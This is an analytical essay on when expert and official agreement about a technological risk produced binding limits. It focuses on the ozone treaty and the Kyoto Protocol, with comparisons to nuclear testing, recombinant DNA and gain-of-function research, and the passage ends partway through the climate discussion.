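# When elite agreement on a technological risk led to action and when it took the place of action

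## What counts as agreement, as action, and as talk in place of action

Leading scientists, officials and company heads have publicly agreed several times that a technology was dangerous. Sometimes governments or funders then limited it. In other cases the statements and conferences continued, with only weak limits or none. Most of the evidence on what separates the two outcomes comes from five cases: ozone-depleting chemicals, greenhouse gases, nuclear weapons tests, recombinant DNA (genetic material that biologists splice together from different sources) and gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a microbe more transmissible or more harmful in order to study it. Governments now face the same decision about whether to limit artificial intelligence.

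At the end of 1984, the effort to protect the ozone layer looked like one of the failures. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had run treaty talks since January 1982. In October 1984, according to UNEP's *Report of the Working Group on Its Work at the First Part* (1984), delegates in Geneva heard that the forecast loss of ozone had fallen from 18 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent in about five years. Several delegates saw no need for an agreement to limit CFCs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) describes the negotiations as a stalemate through 1984. Less than three years later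 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by more than 95 per cent.

An observer in December 1984 could not have predicted that ending from the state of the talks. While it is happening, a case that has stalled for good looks the same as one in its early years, because in both, experts have warned and officials have met, but no limit exists.

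### Three layers of agreement

Elite agreement means public agreement among leading scientists, officials or industry heads that a technology poses a serious risk. It has to be public because a worry that stays inside a laboratory or a ministry puts no pressure on anyone. People who agree that a risk exists may still disagree about how large it is or what to do about it.

The Geneva delegates had reached little beyond the first of these layers. When one complained of polarised views, another replied that everyone appreciated that a risk existed, although nobody could state its exact nature or significance. Estimates of its size depended on what else happened to the atmosphere. If methane, carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide kept rising, the models showed no fall in total ozone for decades; if chlorine rose far enough, they showed a loss of more than 10 per cent. The delegates were also divided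 on the remedy. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted early cuts in emissions, mostly from spray cans, while the European Economic Community wanted a ceiling on production capacity. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that in January 1985 the group stopped trying to choose and sent both proposals forward as alternative texts.

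Agreement on one layer can also weaken after a government has acted on it. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Sunstein reports that by 1982, members of the American delegation were indicating that they would not have supported the ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. Their support had apparently weakened because estimates of the harm had fallen.

A long list of signatures on a warning is evidence of the first layer of agreement and sometimes of the second. A rule also needs the third, because someone has to specify which activity must stop, by how much and by when. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, finds that consensus on the norms for developing and using a technology was a key theme in all four histories. That kind of consensus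 requires more than a shared belief in danger.

### A ladder of commitment

Commitments differ in what it costs to break them. The ladder below runs from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Rung | Cost of breaking it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Embarrassment at most | Rio Declaration on environment and development, 1992 |
| Voluntary pledge | Loss of reputation | European industry codes on CFC emissions |
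| Moratorium (a temporary halt) | Disapproval of colleagues, where the halt is voluntary | Biologists' pause on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 |
| Funding condition | Loss of the grant | US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, 1976 |
| National law | Fines or prosecution | US ban on CFCs in most spray cans, 1978 |
| Treaty with limits | Breach of international law; other parties may stop complying | Limited Test Ban Treaty on nuclear tests, 1963 |
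| Treaty with limits and penalties | Loss of trade | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |

A document's wording often shows how firmly it binds the parties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, not creating obligations, and it gives the Rio Declaration as an example.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts how the response to the risks of recombinant DNA went from an open letter to a city ordinance in three years. A group under Paul Berg of Stanford published the letter, which asked fellow biologists to halt certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and many complied. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar, California, recommended continuing the halt and proposed safety rules. The National Institutes of Health, which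 pays for much American medical research, based its guidelines of June 1976 on those proposals and applied them to the researchers it funded. Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further in February 1977 with an ordinance covering research within its limits.

Binding action means a rule that limits the risky activity and carries a legal, financial or trade penalty for breach. On the ladder, funding conditions and everything above them count as binding, because a funder, a court or another government can penalize a breach. Moratoriums and everything below them do not, because those who made the promise can drop it and face only criticism. The exception is a moratorium that a government imposes by withholding money, which belongs with the funding conditions.

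Treaties that set limits but state no penalty are hard to classify. They count as binding once they are in force, because under the general law of treaties a serious breach allows the other parties to suspend or end the agreement. If a country breaks a treaty banning nuclear tests, for example, its rivals may resume their own. The targets under the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate do not count as binding, even though the agreement is a treaty. Countries write their own plans for cutting emissions, and CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem* notes that there is no way to enforce them.

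A stronger form of action does not guarantee a larger effect. The American spray-can ban was only a national law, yet aerosol production in the country fell by nearly 95 per cent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an international treaty that limited emissions, but it set no limit for China. Coverage also varies. The NIH guidelines applied to researchers with NIH funding but not to privately funded laboratories.

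### How a treaty comes to bind

Governments often negotiate environmental treaties in two stages. A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves specific limits to later agreements, called protocols. For ozone, the Vienna Convention of 1985 is the framework, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 contains the limits. ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' oral histories, describes the Vienna Convention as "a simple framework for cooperation and research" that said very little about emissions. Such a convention is legally a treaty, but it requires about as much of its members as a statement does.

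Signing does not usually bind a country to a treaty of this kind. According to the United Nations guide, a state that signs expresses willingness to continue the treaty-making process and must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to be bound when it ratifies the treaty, and many governments need approval at home before they can do so. The treaty must then enter into force, which typically happens after a fixed number of states have ratified it. Some treaties also require particular states to be among them.

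These steps can be years apart. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but it took effect in September 1988, a year after they had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which is based on it. They agreed on the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, and Russia's ratification brought it into force in 2005. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty dates from 1996, and Vermeer still listed it in 2024 as signed but not enforced. Parties can also change a treaty's limits after it takes effect. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided in 1992 to end CFC production in developed countries by 1996, when damage proved worse than they had expected.

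### Why agreement may not be enough

Governments can agree on the risk, its size and the remedy, and still do nothing, because each would prefer to free-ride, benefiting from the others' restraint without taking on the burden itself. CORE Econ models free-riding as a game between two large countries, each of which can restrict its emissions or carry on as usual.

In *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, if one of two countries restricts, both receive a benefit of 3. If both restrict, each receives 5. Restricting costs a country 4.

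| | B restricts | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A carries on** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If country B restricts, country A gets 1 by restricting and 3 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets −1 by restricting and 0 by carrying on. A does better by carrying on in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both end up with 0 when they could have had 1 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries can accept the science and every number in the table and still fail to act.

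The result depends on the numbers. If restricting cost 1 instead of 4, a country that acted alone would get 2, which beats 0, and a country that joined a restricting partner would get 4, which beats 3. Both would restrict without a treaty. Sunstein argues that the United States was in this position on ozone, because it stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, but not on the Kyoto Protocol. In both cases officials responded to the costs and benefits they perceived at the time, whether or not the estimates were right.

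A penalty changes the game differently. If the cost is 4 again and any country that restricts imposes a trade penalty worth 2.5 on a partner that does not (ignoring what the penalty costs the country imposing it), free-riding yields 0.5 instead of 3, less than the 1 from joining in. But restricting alone still yields −1, so each country will restrict only if it expects the other to. CORE Econ calls this a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual inaction are both stable.

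The economist Nordhaus (2015) modelled climate treaties among many countries and found that, without sanctions on outsiders, the only stable coalitions were those that cut emissions very little. Small trade penalties could sustain a large coalition with deep cuts. The Montreal Protocol had such penalties. *Earth stewardship* credits the treaty's success in part to the threat of trade restrictions on countries that stayed out, and *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the import and export bans stopped manufacturers from moving to those countries and selling back to members.

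### When talk replaces action

Replacement means that statements, forums or pledges relieve the pressure for binding action and no binding action follows. It is easy to check whether people talked and whether a rule exists, but harder to show that a rule would have been more likely without the talk.

Claims of this kind are common and difficult to support. Fearon, in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (online 2011), observes that political scientists routinely assess a cause by imagining a case without it, and that the status of this method is unclear. Runhardt, in *Counterfactual Evidence for Causal Claims in Case Studies* (2018), argues that observations from the case itself are not enough. The researcher also has to use other cases, social theory or statistical regularities to defend a claim about what would otherwise have happened.

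Sunstein calls the European codes on CFC emissions symbolic action, which governments took in preference to regulation. The codes coincided with years of inaction, but a comparison with the United States, which did legislate, cannot establish that they caused any of it. American consumers had already cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while the public in most European countries was fairly indifferent, so there may have been little pressure in Europe for a code to relieve. Chemical producers were also lobbying European governments against limits.

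Better evidence that agreement took the place of action would be a draft law that a government withdrew, citing an industry pledge as the reason, or a campaign for regulation that wound down once its leaders had seats on a new forum. A comparison with a similar country that had no pledge and went on to legislate would also help. The founders' papers could help show whether governments set up what the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls an empty institution, a body designed not to deliver policy.

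Talk may also help produce a rule later. At the close of the January 1985 session, UNEP's executive director told delegates that their unfinished work on CFC limits had established "a well of mutual trust". He had good reason to describe the talks favorably, but governments did sign the Vienna Convention two months later, and the Montreal Protocol was built on it. That protocol came thirteen years after Rowland and Molina's warning, so a decade without a rule is weak evidence that talk has replaced action. Unless someone can show that the talk reduced the pressure to act, it is safer to say that no binding action has followed yet.

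### The five cases in dates

In the table, "broad agreement" means agreement on the first layer, that a serious risk exists. The climate row includes only international limits, so it leaves out national measures such as the carbon tax Finland introduced in 1990. In the ozone row, the first binding rule came before the first broad agreement because the United States could legislate without waiting for other countries.

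| Case | First warning | First broad agreement | First binding rule | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974, Rowland and Molina's paper | 1980, UNEP recommendation to reduce CFC use | 1978, US spray-can ban; 1987, Montreal Protocol | Treaty with limits and trade penalties; every UN member belongs |
| Climate change | 1896, first calculation of warming from carbon dioxide; 1965, scientists' report to the US president | 1985, scientists' conference at Villach, Austria; 1992, framework convention | 1997, Kyoto Protocol (in force 2005) | Paris Agreement of 2015, with national plans that nobody can enforce |
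| Nuclear testing | 1954, fallout from a US test sickens a Japanese fishing crew | 1958, petition to the UN from more than 9,000 scientists | 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty | Ban on tests in the air, in space and under water; the 1996 ban on all tests was not in force in 2024 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973, scientists' letter to the US National Academy of Sciences | 1975, Asilomar conference | 1976, NIH guidelines | Funding condition, which NIH loosened in stages from 1978 |
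| Gain-of-function research | 2011, alarm over experiments that let bird flu spread between ferrets | 2012, researchers' voluntary pause, with the size of the risk in dispute | 2013–14, US funding review, then a halt to new funding | US executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments pending a new policy |

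## Cheap substitutes and national self-interest: how agreement on ozone became binding cuts

The United States restricted CFCs in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol and well before scientists agreed on how much ozone the chemicals would destroy. The law covered only their use in spray cans, but it changed what American manufacturers stood to gain from a treaty.

### From a hypothesis to a ban on spray cans

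Manufacturers liked CFCs because they neither burn nor poison people. The same stability lets the molecules reach the stratosphere intact, where strong ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Rowland and Molina described in 1974 what would happen next:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, loses it and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Some CFCs last a century or more, so the damage would continue long after factories stopped making them.

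In 1971, three years before the paper appeared, researchers had linked ozone loss to skin cancer. Sunstein cites a suggestion from that year that a 1 per cent loss would cause 7,000 more cases a year. Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs, and the press covered the story heavily. A senior executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative". Industry representatives said that waiting a year while research continued would do no harm.

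American consumers turned away from aerosol sprays before the government acted. Giving them up was a small sacrifice, and Sunstein thinks this mattered as much as the vividness of skin cancer. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. That standard did not require proof of damage, and nobody had yet measured lower ozone, stronger ultraviolet radiation or harm. The following year the EPA banned CFC propellants under a separate law on toxic substances, but exempted uses it judged essential.

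European governments had the same research but chose voluntary emissions codes. CFC exports earned Britain foreign exchange, and the country's main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), had great influence over the government. Companies across the European Community warned that regulation could eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. As American emissions fell, Europe became the larger emitter.

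### Talks without limits

Little happened in Washington for two years after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980. Then in 1983 the American delegation began asking other countries to ban CFCs in spray cans. Sunstein links the change partly to the arrival of a new EPA head, William Ruckelshaus, and notes that the proposal would have cost the United States almost nothing, since it had already made those cuts. The Europeans preferred a ceiling on production capacity, which they also already met and which suited them because their plants had capacity to spare.

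In March 1985 the negotiators settled for the Vienna Convention, without limits, and asked UNEP to continue the talks on a protocol.

Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic stations had fallen by about 40 per cent since 1957. The forecasts that delegates had been discussing in Geneva were of a few per cent lost worldwide, and none predicted a loss this large. The models left out reactions on clouds in the extremely cold polar stratosphere. A ring of winds, the polar vortex, traps the cold air each winter, and when sunlight returns in spring, chlorine destroys ozone very quickly.

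The discovery did not settle the argument. In 1985 the Americans were also warning of a sudden collapse in ozone concentrations, and European leaders accused them of scare-mongering. In a 1986 assessment, NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) predicted that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses. A panel that NASA set up did not confirm that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole until March 1988, six months after governments had agreed on the Montreal Protocol.

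### DuPont changes its position

In 1986 DuPont endorsed an international freeze on CFC emissions. The company still maintained that the chemicals posed no imminent hazard and described the freeze as a precaution.

Sunstein says DuPont's reasons remain unclear, but he lists several likely ones. CFCs were not especially profitable, and defending them hurt the company's reputation. American producers had made progress on substitutes and expected to do better with them than their foreign rivals would. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed replacements in secret. DuPont also warned that without a broad agreement, other manufacturers would move production to countries that had not signed, which suggests that it expected to face limits and wanted its competitors to face them too.

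The 1978 ban had taken away a large part of the American market while European companies kept theirs, so American producers had less to lose from a treaty and more reason to want one.

Spray-can makers had cheap substitutes for CFCs in the 1970s, when other propellants and pump sprays were on sale. Refrigeration was harder, because replacements for CFC coolants still needed years of development in 1986. Companies had little reason to pay for that work unless they expected regulation, such as a treaty, to create a market. The prospect of substitutes in turn made a treaty easier to accept.

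DuPont's change of position was also limited. A freeze would have let it keep selling as much as before. The company did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, days after the NASA panel reported.

### What the Americans expected to gain

Negotiations became serious in December 1986, when the United States proposed cuts of 95 per cent. Some officials in the Reagan administration agreed with industry that a freeze was enough. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution urging the president to stand by the "original position" and seek an immediate freeze, a prompt cut of at least half and eventually the virtual elimination of the chemicals. The treaty itself did not exist yet. The Senate unanimously approved its ratification in March 1988.

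The dispute inside the administration continued after the resolution. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulation, was sceptical of strong controls, while the EPA supported them. A study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped to settle the dispute by showing that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, whether it used the EPA's cost estimate or the industry's.

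The EPA's estimates for the United States, which Sunstein takes from Barrett, compare the treaty with unilateral American action. Monetary values are in billions of 1985 dollars.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs to the US | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
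| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

The cost is the same in both cases because American companies would make the same cuts. Sunstein concludes from these figures that the United States gained even by acting alone. But acting alone would only have delayed the damage. As the bottom row shows, growing emissions elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100 as if the United States had done nothing. The government therefore had a reason to cut emissions in any case, and a much larger reason to seek a treaty, because other countries' participation was worth another $2.2 trillion to Americans.

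The benefits come mostly from health. Without controls, the EPA projected more than 5 million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 and more than 25 million cases of cataract. A 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce those figures to about 200,000 and 2 million. To estimate the benefits in dollars, analysts had to model the atmosphere almost two centuries ahead, put a price on each death, and choose a discount rate, the annual percentage by which they reduce the value of future benefits. They chose a low rate, which matters a great deal over such a long period. A benefit of $1,000 a century from now is worth about $138 today at a rate of 2 per cent, and little more than $1 at 7 per cent.

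Even for the United States acting alone, the estimated benefits were 65 times the costs, so most errors in the model would not have changed the conclusion, though a much higher discount rate could have removed much of that margin. Sunstein grants that the EPA may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable, but notes that no systematic analysis in the late 1980s suggested the treaty was a bad deal for the country.

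Estimates for the whole world are rougher. Sunstein, building on a 1997 Canadian study, puts the cost of the protocol up to 2060 at $235 billion and the avoided damage to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion. The benefits exceed the cost even without counting the cancers prevented.

### How the treaty works

Delegates from more than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States wanted a 95 per cent cut in CFCs, and the European Community wanted a freeze. They agreed to freeze CFCs and then cut them in steps, reaching 50 per cent by 1998, and from 1992 to freeze the three main halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. The limits cover production and consumption, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot meet its target by closing its factories and buying the same chemicals abroad.

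The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first to ratify would not have to make cuts while most of the market made none. The treaty entered into force in January 1989.

Members can tighten the schedule for any chemical already on the list without negotiating a new treaty. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a sufficiently large majority can decide. The new limit then binds every member without further ratification. Adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. This design let members turn a compromise into a ban quite quickly. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward.

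The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The restrictions also extended to products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The penalty for staying out grew as more producing countries joined, because non-members had fewer places to buy the chemicals and fewer customers for goods that used them.

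Poorer countries had a different objection. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of its CFCs. The protocol let developing countries increase their use, up to a set level, for ten years before they had to begin cutting. But its promises of financial help were vague, and neither India nor China joined at first. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members still finance the fund. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reported agreement on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest unspent funds.

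### Interests, experts and rivalry

Sunstein and Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, attribute the outcome to national interest, arguing that governments supported cuts when they expected to gain from them. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on enforcement and on leakage, the movement of polluting production to countries without limits.

The political scientist Peter Haas gave more credit to experts. He argued in 1992 that the negotiations were shaped by an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. The network included atmospheric scientists and officials at UNEP and the EPA. It gave governments a common understanding of the danger and kept the United States committed to strong controls.

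*Ozone Histories of Convenience* (Grundmann, 2012) disputes the cost-benefit explanation. It responds to a newspaper article in which Sunstein presented Reagan's ozone policy as a model for climate action. Grundmann considers this a rewriting of history to serve a present-day purpose. In Grundmann's account, a coalition of scientists and officials won despite long resistance from the White House, whose tactics backfired. American manufacturers wanted their European competitors to face similar rules, and the European Community gave way after the Greens entered the German parliament.

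The order of events supports Grundmann on the formal analysis. DuPont changed its position in 1986, and the United States had already proposed deep cuts when the Senate asked the president to stand by the proposal. The Council of Economic Advisers' study came later, so it cannot have produced the American position, although it may have stopped the administration from abandoning it. The 1978 ban came earlier still, when the calculation was a simple one about spray cans.

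The charge of hindsight is weaker against the EPA's estimates, which were made at the time and overestimated the cost, because new technology made the change cheaper than expected. Sunstein's longer article also claims only that officials, companies and voters shared an informal sense that the cuts were cheap and the danger was large, which is more modest than the claim Grundmann attacks. This version fits the events better. It explains why the United States asked in 1983 for a rule it already met, why Britain resisted while ICI was exporting CFCs, and why the European Community wanted a complete phase-out by 1990, when ICI had begun to see a market in substitutes. But it is hard to refute, since almost any government decision can be attributed to an interest the government perceived.

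Haas's explanation does not fit Britain well. British scientists discovered the ozone hole, but their government kept opposing deep cuts for at least two more years. If shared expertise were enough, Britain should have acted early. The network does help explain the size of the cuts. A freeze would have satisfied DuPont and some of Reagan's own officials. Sunstein himself quotes the policy scholar Edward Parson, who thought the most important factor behind the 50 per cent figure was a group of activist American officials who took an extreme position and held it through months of opposition at home and abroad.

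The German Greens first won seats in 1983, but European leaders were still dismissing American warnings in 1985, and the Community still wanted only a freeze in 1987. The Greens may have influenced the German government, but given these dates, other causes are also possible. There is better evidence that rivalry between manufacturers mattered, because DuPont itself warned about competitors in countries outside the treaty.

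National and commercial interests therefore best explain who wanted limits and when, but the limits were deep because a few officials persisted. The treaty's existence also needs explaining, because many countries cut CFCs before it took effect and by more than it required. Sunstein notes that they might have made some of these cuts anyway, but that the approaching obligations and the information exchanged during the talks may have prompted them to act.

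### How the treaty has held up

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. All countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) reported that global emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Researchers using stations in South Korea and Japan later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found foam factories using the gas. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level. Governments' own production reports had not shown the problem, which scientists found by measuring the air.

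That kind of checking is now becoming harder. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, September 2026) reported WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. When the members met in Kigali that November, they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on stronger measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also discussed HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, because the amount in the atmosphere does not match what countries report emitting. They asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged governments to share their measurements voluntarily.

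HFCs replaced the CFCs and other ozone-destroying coolants that the treaty phased out. They do not harm ozone, but they warm the climate, and by 2016 their use was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. After seven years of negotiation, members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which requires developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and developing countries to cut them by 80 or 85 per cent in the 2040s. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The Secretariat expects the cuts to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The amendment extended a working treaty to a climate problem, in a sector where substitutes existed for many uses.

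The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and the size of the hole in a single year is a poor guide to that recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), with a maximum ozone deficit more than 25 per cent below the 1990–2010 average. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and notes that ozone concentrations inside the hole stayed above those of the worst years in the early 2000s.

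The official scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 edition updates the underlying trends. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

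Those dates may slip because of an exemption in the protocol. Negotiators did not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because they assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that emissions from this exempt use could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

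## High costs and free-riding: why agreement on climate produced weaker obligations

Climate diplomacy began much as ozone diplomacy had, with a scientific warning, a framework convention and then a protocol that set limits. But the climate protocol required little of most countries, and the United States never joined it. In 2015 governments moved to a system in which each country chooses its own target.

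### From an estimate to a framework convention

In July 1979 nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days at Woods Hole. The White House science office wanted to know how far it could trust predictions of warming. The National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The group searched for overlooked effects that might make the warming negligible and found none. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, also gave 3°C as its best estimate, with a narrower range.

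Charney's group warned that the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so that by the time people noticed it, much more would be unavoidable. Governments were unlikely to get an early shock like the ozone hole. The group recommended no limit on emissions. It studied only how the climate would respond to carbon dioxide and did not consider itself competent to predict future emissions.

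Nine years later, more than 300 scientists and policymakers from 46 countries met in Toronto at the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988). They called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, with industrialized countries going first, and for a fund partly financed by a levy on those countries' fossil fuels. They estimated that stabilizing the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would take cuts of more than 50 per cent. The participants agreed on a danger, its rough size and a remedy, but they had no power to commit their governments to any of it.

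Heads of government were more cautious. A United Nations document records that the leaders of the main Western economies agreed in 1989 that a framework convention was urgently needed, but left concrete commitments to protocols that would be added later as the evidence required. The issue did attract scientific interest. According to the *Final Conference Statement* (1990), 747 people from 116 countries took part in the scientific and technical sessions of the Second World Climate Conference.

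In 1992, governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, agreeing to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Developed countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The European Community had wanted to make this a firm commitment, but the United States had not. The binding duties were mostly to count emissions, report them and adopt national programmes of some kind. The US Senate approved the treaty within months.

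### What scientists agreed on, and what they were not asked

Several researchers have since measured the scientific agreement. The historian Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of climate papers from 1993 to 2003. Three-quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that people were warming the planet, none rejected this, and the rest took no position.

In 2013 John Cook and colleagues classified almost 12,000 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Two-thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97 per cent of the others attributed it to people. Critics objected that the well-known 97 per cent figure leaves out most of the abstracts. But when Cook's team asked authors to rate their own full papers, only about a third of those papers took no position, and agreement among the rest was again 97 per cent. Mark Lynas and colleagues later checked a random sample of 3,000 papers published since 2012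 and found four sceptical ones.

Surveys of scientists found similar agreement. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman reported that 82 per cent of some 3,100 earth scientists considered human activity a significant cause of warming. Of the 77 who specialized in climate and published mostly on it, 75 did.

All of these studies measured agreement about the cause of warming, and none asked how much warming would be acceptable, how fast emissions should fall or which countries should bear the cost. Scientists have no special authority on that last question, and governments had conflicting interests in it. In their 2008 *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag and Dinan of the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, collected figures that show why those interests conflicted. The damage estimates come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, and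 a negative loss is a gain.

| | Share of world emissions, 2000 | Share of past emissions, 1850–2002 | Expected loss from 2.5°C of warming, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.6% | 29.3% | 0.45% |
| China | 14.7% | 7.6% | 0.22% |
| European Union | 14.0% | 26.5% | 2.83% |
| Russia | 5.7% | 8.1% | −0.65% |
| India | 5.6% | 2.2% | 4.93% |

The two largest emitters expected to lose little, while India expected to lose a great deal and could do little about it alone. The Toronto participants had thought that no country was likely to benefit overall from such rapid change, but on these estimates Russia would benefit. The choice of emissions measure also matters, because China could cite past emissions to argue that the West should pay, while American senators could point to the growth in China's emissions.

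### The Senate's vote and the Kyoto targets

In Berlin in 1995, governments agreed, with the Clinton administration's support, to negotiate emissions limits for industrialized countries only. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution asking the president not to sign any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit American emissions without new commitments from developing countries in the same period. Sunstein points out that the Montreal Protocol would have failed the second condition, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. He concludes that the senators were in effect asking for no commitments at all. The resolution had no legal force, but the president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty.

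Five months later, in Kyoto, the administration accepted a treaty that did not meet the condition. Industrialized countries would bring their combined emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The targets were cuts of 7 per cent for the United States, 6 per cent for Japan and 8 per cent for the European Union. Developing countries accepted no limits on their emissions.

Several of these promises cost less to keep than they appeared to. Russia only had to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, and economic collapse had already taken them 30 per cent below that. It could sell the difference to other countries as emission permits. Germany's emissions were down by 10 per cent after East German industry failed. American emissions kept rising and were almost 16 per cent above the 1990 level by 2004. Sunstein judges that the United States faced by far the largest real cost.

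The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It took effect without the United States in 2005. A member that exceeded its emissions target had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, and could not sell permits in the meantime. The protocol had no trade penalties like those in the ozone treaty. A country could escape the consequences of missing its target by refusing a target for the next period or by leaving, as Canada did.

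### Why the treaty looked like a bad bargain

Sunstein takes estimates of Kyoto's costs and benefits from Nordhaus and Boyer. They are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| | United States acts alone | United States, if all members comply | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 0 | 12 | 96 |
| Costs | 325 | 325 | 217 to 338 |
| Net benefits | −325 | −313 | −119 to −242 |

The range for the world depends on whether the money that eastern Europe would earn from selling permits counts as a gain. (The published totals do not add up exactly.)

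The benefits were small because the treaty would have lowered the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, by Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate. Emissions in developing countries would keep growing, past emissions would go on warming the planet, and members had promised only to return their own emissions to slightly below the 1990 level. The costs were high because almost every part of an economy burned fossil fuels, most of which had no cheap replacement in 1997.

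The estimated benefits to the United States of acting alone to protect the ozone layer were 65 times the costs, whereas its estimated costs under Kyoto were 27 times the benefits, even if every member complied. That is worse than a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country gains if all of them restrict emissions. Free-riding therefore explains only part of the American refusal. It explains more about the treaty's design, since developing countries had good reason to let richer ones pay, and exempting them removed most of the potential benefit to the United States.

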